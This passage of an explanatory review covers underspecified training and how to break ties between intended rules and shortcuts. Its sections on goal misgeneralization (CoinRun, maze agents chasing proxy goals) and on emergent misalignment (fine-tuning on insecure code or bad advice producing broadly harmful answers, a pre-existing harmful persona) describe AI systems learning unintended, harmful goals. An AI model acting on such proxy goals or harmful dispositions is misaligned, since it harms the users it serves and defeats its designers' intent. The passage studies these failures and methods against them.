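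Kaşkaya and Şen did not identify a shortcut that would explain the differences between seeds, but they found one possible gap in the training data. The box-based system failed badly on nine of the Nigerian patients when outlining whole tumours, and four of those nine seemed to have tumours low in the brain and near the midline. None of the detector's 258 training patients had a tumour there, and data without such cases can't determine how a detector should handle them. The evidence is tentative, because the locations came from an automatic rule and two of the four scans may have been incomplete.

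*Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) compared six models for detecting glaucoma across four public collections of eye photographs, and included an analysis of five seeds. One model had an average AUC of 0.897 on new images from the collection used to train it, but only 0.580 on the other collections, which differed in their cameras, patients and labelling standards.

A fall like this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model, but it is not by itself evidence of a tie, because a structural shortcut or different definitions of glaucoma could also cause it.

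### What external validation can reveal

External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital or collection not used in its training. It can reveal failures that an ordinary held-out test misses, as it did for pneumonia and COVID-19 models.

A model that performs well at a new hospital may still be using a shortcut instead of the intended rule, because the shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well at new hospitals as at those that supplied the training data. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both sites, a model could use sex to predict COVID-19 and appear to generalise. Patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both of the study's image collections.

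Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem either. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, the networks again did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere.

A poor result can also come from a difference in labelling. In the glioma study, experts may have drawn tumour boundaries more generously on the Nigerian scans. The marked tumours had 1.63 times the median volume of those in the original collection, though the tumours themselves may have been larger. If the labelling did differ, a detector that had learned the original convention would score lower even if it found every tumour.

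External tests are often small as well. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A model trained only on NIH images had no significant loss of accuracy in Indiana, but its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A developer who had tested it only in Indiana might have concluded that it would work at other hospitals.

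External validation applies to the particular model tested, so a hospital that retrains it with a new seed would need to repeat the external test. The hospital would need to check both calibration and AUC, since AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on whether its predicted risks are accurate.

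## When the tied rules are goals

The medical models gave one answer per patient, whereas in reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions in an environment. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick each action, so that it earns more reward. Designers choose the reward with a goal in mind. If another goal would earn the same reward in every training environment, the rewards contain no information about which goal the designers meant. The unwanted goal is called a proxy goal, the counterpart of a classifier's shortcut.

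Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term for cases where an agent still acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it had a different goal. An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has a capability failure instead.

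"Goal" here describes behaviour. Formally, an agent counts as goal-directed if its path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of arbitrary ones. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeking mixture and 30 under the arbitrary one, so it counted as goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a route and then got lost did not count, because its path had a negative log probability of 72 under the goal-seeking mixture and 69 under the arbitrary one.

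### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated varied levels, so agents could not memorise them. In these levels, "reach the coin" and "go as far right as possible" lead to the same moves and earn the same reward, which makes them an agreement tie.

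The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different seeds did the same. An agent that looked for the coin would have earned just as much in training, so this was not a structural failure.

Counting the coins an agent collects is a poor test of its goal, because an agent that is only heading right can bump into a coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this predicted, so they may not have ignored it completely.

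Agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more often still when the share was larger. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. In most of those levels, the coin was at least a short distance from the end.

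Small displacements worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within a region around that corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

More than two goals can fit the CoinRun training data. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers made the end wall permeable to distinguish "move right" from "reach the wall". The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor's behaviour therefore fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", and neither fits "reach the coin".

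### What decides between two goals

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach objects such as a red cross. Both teams used convolutional networks, so a general preference for colour or shape in such networks can't explain both results.

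Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. Preferences learned in the first stage still influenced an agent's choices after the second, even when the objects shared no features. When they shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object. For example, an agent that already seeks red things can find a red ring without learning anything about rings. Earlier training acts much like a prior, and reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

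Gradient training can also enlarge an initial preference between two goals that earn equal reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an agent that follows one of several fixed policies, choosing policy i with probability wᵢ. These probabilities are proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and training changes only the numbers ηᵢ. If policy i earns rᵢ on average and the whole mixture earns r̄, gradient ascent gives

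dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose policies 1 and 2, with weights w₁ and w₂, both earn the highest reward, r\*. The logarithm of w₁/w₂ changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r\* − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. As long as some worse policy keeps r̄ below r\*, the ratio keeps shifting toward whichever of the two started with more weight.

For instance, suppose an agent starts out pursuing the proxy goal with probability 0.3, the intended goal with probability 0.2, and a useless policy with probability 0.5. The two goals earn 1 and the useless policy earns 0. By the time the useless policy's probability has fallen to 1%, the proxy goal has about 82% and the intended goal 17%. The odds of the proxy goal over the intended one have risen from 1.5:1 to nearly 5:1, although both goals always earned the same reward. A Bayesian learner would have left the odds at 1.5:1. In a real network, training also changes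 the policies themselves, so this is a possible mechanism rather than a prediction for any particular agent.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the problem generally. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. If α is zero, as in the original CoinRun set-up, training never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy goal perfectly. If α is small but positive, the two goals are nearly tied in training.

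Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training only gets within some margin ε of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, the policies within that margin include one that pursues the proxy goal and falls more than βC short in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy, because it doesn't account for the optimiser's bias towards some policies over others.

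The alternative is to minimise regret, which is the best reward possible on a level minus the reward the policy earns there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π with the smallest worst-case regret,

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)],

where Λ can be any distribution over the available levels and G is the average regret. A policy that acts optimally on every level has no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero. Any policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one in deployment. The share α has dropped out of the result. (This version assumes that the agent can see the whole level. The guarantee is weaker if it can't.)

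Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three maze environments, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%, plus runs at 0% and 100%. They drew levels at random from a fixed distribution for average-reward training. For regret-based training, they used an adversary, a program that stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. They tested a simpler adversary that could only replay levels it had drawn from the training distribution, and a more advanced one, called ACCEL, that could also edit them.

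| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed by average-reward training | Result of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where average-reward training failed |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys, though only opening chests earns reward | About 10% | Mixed, depending on how the adversary estimated regret |

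When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best reward for each level, it worked in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, including α = 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

A developer normally wouldn't know the best possible reward, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest reward the agent had earned on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than average-reward training in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance. The estimate of how much better the agent could have done was therefore too low, which made the adversary less likely to select those levels.

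The theorem also lets the adversary choose any level, but a real adversary has to find it first. If α is zero and edits can't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, the adversary never finds a level where pursuing the proxy goal causes regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL could succeed even at α = 0, but only when edits could create distinguishing levels. Minimax regret makes much better use of rare evidence, but it can't resolve a tie that holds on every level training can reach. It also needs the reward to be right on the rare levels, and a designer who had never considered what should happen when the cheese is away from the corner might get that reward wrong.

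### Regret in place of loss

Singular learning theory, the source of the free energy formula, originally applied to models that predict data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend it to policies. They define a posterior over weights w by

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w),

where φ is the prior and Gₙ(w) estimates the policy's average regret from n recorded episodes. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those episodes, so the estimate weights each one by how much more or less probable it is under w than under the policy that produced it. The environment's own probabilities cancel in this ratio, and the calculation needs only the policies' action probabilities.

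For a region U around a locally best policy w₀, the free energy is

Fₙ(U) = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms.

This is the earlier formula with regret in place of loss, so λ is now the local learning coefficient of the regret function. If a simple policy's λ is lower than another policy's by Δλ and its regret is higher by ΔG, the posterior gives the simple policy more probability until n/log n reaches Δλ/ΔG.

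The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy's average reward from the same starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but not in a game where a lucky run can beat that average. For policies that are only locally optimal, the proof also requires a condition on the variance.

Reward, unlike log loss, has an arbitrary scale, so the n at which the switch happens also depends on its units. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policies and their λ unchanged but makes ΔG ten times as large, so the switch comes much sooner.

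Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions on a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, an 11 × 11 grid without inner walls. In the main experiment, they put the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They trained 25 agents with different seeds. Regret stayed level for long periods and then fell quickly. The estimated λ rose at each fall.

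| Policy, in order of appearance | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Go to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Elliott and colleagues call this combination of falling regret and rising λ "opposing staircases". With other settings, some agents skipped the corner policy altogether.

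By the formula, a gap of about 200 in λ could keep the posterior on the corner policy until roughly 20,000 episodes if that policy's regret were higher by 0.1, or roughly 250,000 if it were higher by 0.01. These figures are illustrations, since Elliott and colleagues did not test when the posterior itself switches. They describe the exact relation between their posterior and gradient training as an open problem.

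The measurements come from settings where the two policies differ in loss, because the corner policy earns less whenever the cheese is elsewhere. An agent whose training ended during the corner stage would look misaligned, but more training would usually fix it. If the cheese is always in the corner, the corner policy and the cheese-seeking policy both have zero regret. Agents then learn to go to the corner, and further training doesn't push them to change. The λ values in the table don't apply to that case, because what an agent does when the cheese is elsewhere would no longer affect the regret. Nobody has yet shown that going to the corner has the lower λ when the two goals tie exactly.

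### A simple misaligned solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that a system tries to do what a human wants. They point out that developers align language models mainly by shaping the training data, through example conversations or human ratings of the model's answers. They argue that even if the data specify the wanted behaviour so completely that the aligned solution is the single best fit, a misaligned solution that fits slightly worse but has a lower λ may have a higher posterior probability at any realistic amount of data.

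The gap in fit could be very small. Suppose one training example in 4.6 million contradicts the misaligned solution, which loses 4.6 in log probability on each such example. The average gap is then one millionth. After a billion examples, including more than 200 that contradict it, the misaligned solution would still be favored if its λ were more than about 48 below the intended solution's. Nobody knows whether a difference of 48 in λ is large for a modern language model.

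This argument also applies when the goals are not exactly tied. If the aligned solution has lower loss, it will eventually be favoured given enough data, whereas in an exact tie the simpler solution remains favoured however much data is added. The theorem about average-reward training covers both cases, since it only requires levels that distinguish the goals to be rare enough. But the claim that further training can't correct the agent holds only when there are no such levels.

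Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which may sacrifice accuracy for simplicity and worsen the problem. They also worry about patterns that are useful for many goals, such as acquiring resources. Elliott and colleagues suggest that one such general habit might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each task, so a model could learn it despite its higher regret. Neither group has tested this.

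The weakest premise is that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study of small transformers trained on regression problems as evidence that gradient training can move from simple solutions to complex ones, but in that study the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) raises the more hopeful possibility that pretraining has already given a language model concepts close to what the developers mean. The intended behaviour could then be a simpler fit to imperfect feedback than any rule that reproduces the feedback's errors. The paper cites an experiment in which extra unsupervised training on a task's subject matter made a strong model better at recovering the right answers from a weaker model's faulty labels.

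*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. This is a fair reason not to generalize directly from mazes to language models. But a model that can explain the intended goal may still not act on it. For example, BERT could distinguish subjects from objects before fine-tuning, yet many fine-tuned copies didn't use the distinction.

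### Narrow habits and broad dispositions

Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers also gives harmful answers on other subjects, may come from a tie of this kind. Suppose every fine-tuning example pairs a request for code with an insecure program. A model could fit these examples with a narrow habit of writing insecure code or with a broad disposition to harm the user. The examples contain no other kinds of request, so they don't distinguish between the two.

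*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect. When they trained on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a security course, so malice no longer helps to explain the examples.

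*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-behaved model with the same or lower training loss. A few runs looked like exceptions, but their advantage shrank as the researchers collected more answers, as one would expect from noise.

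In most of Zhang and colleagues' other experiments, too, misalignment on unrelated questions increased as the training loss fell. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning strongly favours the broad solution. It doesn't show that the broad and narrow solutions have equal training loss, because they never found a narrow solution whose loss they could compare. Changing the learning rate is also a fairly mild intervention, and all of those runs started from the same pretrained model.

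That starting point may make the broad solution easy to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that exists before fine-tuning and is used in fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If pretraining has already built most of a harmful character, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen it, whereas to produce a narrow habit it must also teach the model when not to be harmful.

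Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of one general disposition. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer.

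Format also mattered, since rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li, Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space associated with misalignment in different models. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). This conflicts with the shared directions reported in the persona study, although the two teams extracted the directions differently.

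If Li, Dai and colleagues are right, "narrow" and "broad" are the ends of a range. Many dispositions fit the fine-tuning data but differ in how widely they apply outside it, and the model's existing representations largely determine how widely the learned one applies. The measured breadth also depends on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that just lengthening the evaluation prompts substantially changes how misaligned a model appears.

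The same tendency can work in the designers' favour. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model trained only to be helpful on two narrow safety topics, harassment and illegal activity. It became safer on other topics too, including some they had filtered out of the training data. Here the broad disposition was the intended rule, so a model that had become safer only on the two trained topics would have failed.

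## What can break a tie

If a shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, developers who want the intended rule have to add something the data don't contain. They can label inputs on which the rules disagree, build in something they already know about the task, or train models that follow different rules and choose between them later. They can also change how often the network sees examples on which the rules agree. Such examples are not evidence for either rule, but they can affect which one the network learns.

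### Labelling inputs on which the rules differ

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to show which rule is right.

For an ideal Bayesian learner, no number of ordinary photographs changes the odds between the two rules. If each rule gives probability 0.99 to its own answer, one photograph of a cow in a desert multiplies the odds for the animal rule by 99. A learner that starts with odds of K to 1 for the shortcut therefore needs about

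ln K / ln 99

distinguishing examples to reach even odds. That is five examples if K is a billion, and only ten if K is a billion billion. These few labels need to be right, though, because each wrong one cancels a correct one.

Neural networks usually need more than a few counterexamples. The 128 clear counterexamples in MNLI did not stop most BERT models from relying on word overlap, perhaps because a network can memorise a few exceptions. Adding 30,000 suitable sentence pairs largely stopped this reliance. For agents, minimax-regret training can make much better use of rare levels that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule, provided that training can reach those levels.

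Someone also has to find the distinguishing examples, and in an agreement tie the training distribution never produces any. In the bracket task, the researchers discarded strings like `))((`, which would have distinguished the two rules. If they had kept them, 18 random strings of length 20 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

The choice of distinguishing examples also matters. Labelling `))((` as False counts against the counting rule, but not against a rule that accepts strings with equal counts if they start with an opening bracket. That rule also rejects `))((`, and it matches the answers of one cluster of the bracket networks. The string `())(` would be a better choice because both shortcuts accept it and only the nesting rule rejects it. But the designers would include it only if they thought of the second shortcut or got lucky.

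Collecting data from a new environment, such as another hospital, requires less foresight. If the rules disagree on a share s of the new inputs, a developer needs to label roughly 3/s randomly chosen inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one on which they disagree. That is about 300 labels if s is 1% and 30,000 if s is 0.01%. If the shortcut works equally well in the new environment, as patients' sex might for a COVID-19 model, s is zero and the tie remains.

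### Building in prior knowledge

Sometimes the designers can't supply distinguishing examples but know something about the form of the intended rule. A doctor may be unable to say exactly how likely a patient is to survive, but can say that a more advanced cancer should not improve the prediction if everything else about the patient stays the same. Developers can turn this into a monotonic constraint, which requires that

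f(x′) ≤ f(x)

whenever x′ is the same as x except for a higher value of the constrained feature, such as cancer stage.

In Bayesian terms, a constraint gives zero prior probability to every rule that violates it. Data on which the shortcut and the intended rule agree never change the odds between them, so a constraint that only the shortcut violates breaks the tie permanently. If both rules satisfy the constraint, it doesn't affect the tie. If the intended rule violates it, no amount of data can correct the mistake.

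Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using data on 85,432 prostate cancer patients in the United States who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. The task was to predict from 23 features whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival. From the survey and further discussion with a specialist, they chose nine features for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. These included age, cancer stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. They then trained models with and without these constraints, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

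Even when trained on about 68,000 patients, the unconstrained model sometimes predicted that survival would rise with a higher cancer stage or PSA level. This happened for both common and rare feature values. The constrained model avoided these reversals, and both models had an AUC of 0.77.

Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 training-set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, to vary how tightly the data constrained the models. At each size, they drew 300 random training sets, trained both kinds of model on each, and tested them on the same 17,087 patients.

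| Training patients | Accuracy of the two kinds of model | Difference between their predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 200 | The constrained models did better | Largest |
| 300 to 8,000 | About the same | Shrank, then levelled off above zero |

The clinicians' knowledge made up for missing data when there were very few patients. With more patients, the constraints no longer improved accuracy, but they still changed how the models made their predictions. We would expect this if the data left several rules nearly tied and the constraints eliminated some of them. But training-set size is an imperfect measure of underspecification, because models trained on small samples also vary more by chance.

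The researchers also reversed the constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall as the cancer became more advanced. These models were significantly less accurate than the unconstrained ones at every size. An accuracy test can therefore detect a badly wrong constraint, but it would not detect one that was wrong only about the questions a constraint has to settle in a tie, because the data leave those questions open.

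The study shows that developers could impose the clinicians' expectations without reducing accuracy. But all the patients came from one database and the same two years, so the results do not show that the constrained models would work better in other hospitals.

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could choose between finished models, as people do when they rate a chatbot's answers. Six clinicians looked at charts for 216 patients, each showing the five features that mattered most to a constrained model and to an unconstrained one. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41% to 54%), so they had no clear overall preference. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more (p = 0.031), which the researchers take as early evidence that such feedback could work. But a clinician's choice between two charts was a much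 weaker guide than the survey's direct question about what the model should do.

The choice of architecture can also act as a constraint. None of the LSTMs in the bracket task learned to count, so a designer who wanted the nesting rule could have used an LSTM. But the designer would have had to know this about LSTMs in advance, whereas the clinicians only had to know about prostate cancer.

### Keeping several hypotheses

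Developers who don't know which shortcut to exclude can train several models that fit the labelled data in different ways. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, does this, but it also needs unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. In the animal example, the unlabelled photographs would have to include some cows on sand or camels on grass, though nobody would have to identify them.

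DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. Each head f_i learns to predict the labels, while a penalty discourages the heads from making related predictions on the unlabelled inputs. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(f_i).

L is the usual loss on the labelled data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the developer chooses, unrelated to the local learning coefficient. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, which measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other. R keeps a head from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label.

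Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head that called every unlabelled cow a camel and every camel a cow would always disagree with an animal classifier while using the same features. Mutual information avoids this problem. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

| Pair of heads | How often they agree | Mutual information |
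|---|---|---|
| Two animal classifiers | 100% | 0.69 |
| An animal classifier and its exact opposite | 0% | 0.69 |
| An animal classifier and a background classifier | 50% | 0 |

The penalty therefore favours one head for the animal and one for the background. It works less well if the two features are also correlated in the unlabelled data. If 90% of those photographs showed an animal on its usual background, the correct pair of heads would have a mutual information of about 0.37, and the penalty would push them away from the two rules. If all of them showed this, the unlabelled data would not help separate the rules.

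At this stage there are several candidate rules but no reason to prefer any of them. To choose one, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top-ranked inputs, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. These labels are informative because the earlier training produced heads that disagree on these inputs. A developer could also label inputs at random, but would waste many labels on inputs where the heads agree.

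Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They removed every labelled training photograph of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. All the methods used two models or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
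|---|---|
| Two independently trained models, averaged | 34.8% |
| Two independently trained models, with labels used to choose one | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels helped very little when the developers could choose only between ordinary models, probably because both had learned to use the background. Training many copies with different seeds therefore does not replace deliberately making them differ.

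DivDis did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. One of these methods added the labelled photographs to the ordinary training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. A few distinguishing examples help more when they are used only to choose between two finished rules, as the Bayesian calculation would suggest. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because DivDis also used the unlabelled photographs.

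The choice doesn't always need new labels. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either part predicted the label. One head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A heat map of the regions that influenced each head showed this on a single training image, so a person who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the right head. The information that broke the tie came from that person's knowledge of the task, as it did with the clinicians' constraints.

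DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, in a standard test where the shortcut was not perfectly accurate. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned with group labels. Without those labels, the rival reached 40.6%. Choosing the better head can't help much if neither head follows the intended rule, and two heads may be too few when many rules fit the data.

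### Disagreement without a final choice

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. The first learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same data, but it pays a penalty when it agrees with the first on the unlabelled inputs. For a task with labels 0 and 1, the penalty on one input is

−ln(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁),

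where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the first model gives to the two labels, and q₀ and q₁ are the second model's. If both models give 99% to the same label, the penalty is about 3.9. If they give 99% to opposite labels, it is about 0.02.

The researchers justify this with a worst-case argument. They assume that some rule is optimal on both the training data and the new data. That rule is unknown, but it must be one of those that fit the training data. The first model's error on the new data can therefore be no larger than its disagreement there with the most different rule that fits the training data. The second model is an attempt to find this most different rule. If the two models still agree closely, the first is probably safe to use, provided the second is about as different as it could be.

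Pagliardini and colleagues offer two ways to use the finished models. A developer who has some labels from the new setting can use them to pick one model. Otherwise, the developer can average the models' predictions, which gives probabilities near one half wherever the models confidently disagree. Averaging doesn't break the tie, but it shows users which cases the training data don't settle, and a clinic could send those cases to a doctor.

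Teney and colleagues had earlier encouraged diversity in another way. They trained a set of models on the features produced by a fixed, pretrained network, penalised the models for being sensitive to the same features, and then selected one to use. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that this method can only find rules based on features that the pretrained network has kept. If that network has discarded the shape of the animal, none of the models can use it. Lee and colleagues' version of the method reached only 33.4% on the modified Waterbirds data, but they used just two models, and Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that the method needs more.

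A more recent method keeps several hypotheses while the model is in use. In test-time adaptation, a trained network adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives, commonly by minimising the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that different solutions can meet this objective equally well. They adapted one network to blurred photographs five times, each with a different seed.

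| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given one of the worst results, because entropy measures how confident a network is, not whether it is right. In a task with two labels, a 99% prediction has the same entropy whichever label it favors.

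Shamsi and colleagues separately adapt three copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals. A penalty keeps the copies from becoming too similar. In one version, the penalty applies when small changes to the input affect the entropy of the copies' predictions in similar ways. The final prediction combines all three copies instead of selecting a single hypothesis.

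They tested this on 15 kinds of image corruption, adapting a vision transformer to one image at a time. The best existing method averaged 60.6% accuracy. Three copies without a penalty reached 62.2%, and the penalties raised this to about 63%. So more than half of the improvement came from just using several copies. Combining the copies also made the results more stable. On blurred photographs like those in the table, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.8 percentage points to 0.3, even without a penalty.

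The method also raised average accuracy on the ordinary Waterbirds data from 86.5% to 89.2%, but an average does not show how well the networks handled the hardest combination of bird and background. Combining predictions protects against one bad copy, but if two of the three copies follow a shortcut, the combined answer usually will too, and no later step uses labels that could correct it.

### Reweighting examples on which the rules agree

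When two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (λ), which depends on the mix of training examples. Designers might therefore be able to favour the intended rule by changing that mix, without adding any example that the shortcut gets wrong. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and tested it on the bracket task.

To decide which strings to add, they estimated susceptibilities. They sampled many settings of the weights close to a trained solution w\* and calculated, for each string x,

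χₓ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w\*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w)],

where L is the average loss over the training distribution and ℓₓ is the loss on string x. Up to a constant, this is how fast the average excess loss near the solution would change if x became slightly more common in training. The usual estimate of λ is proportional to that excess loss, so Wang and Murfet predicted that adding strings with a high susceptibility would raise λ.

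Every string has one susceptibility near the counting solution and another near the nesting solution. To favour nesting, the designers want to raise λ for counting and lower it for nesting. The smallest change in the data that should do both gives each string extra weight roughly in proportion to

χₓ(counting) − χₓ(nesting).

(The proportion is exact if the two sets of susceptibilities are equally large overall.)

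Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of 1,024 ordinary training strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the three networks closest to nesting with the three closest to counting, and looked for strings whose susceptibility differed widely between the two groups. Among the strings labelled False, two types stood out.

| Type | Definition | Example | Prediction |
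|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | A properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets | `(())))` | Raises λ for nesting |
| Almost equal | The counts differ by two, and the string mostly has more closing than opening brackets up to each point | `))()` | Raises λ for counting |

Both rules reject both types because the counts are unequal. Almost-nested strings would plausibly be hard for a nesting network. If the network looks for positions where more brackets have closed than opened, it will find only two, at the very end.

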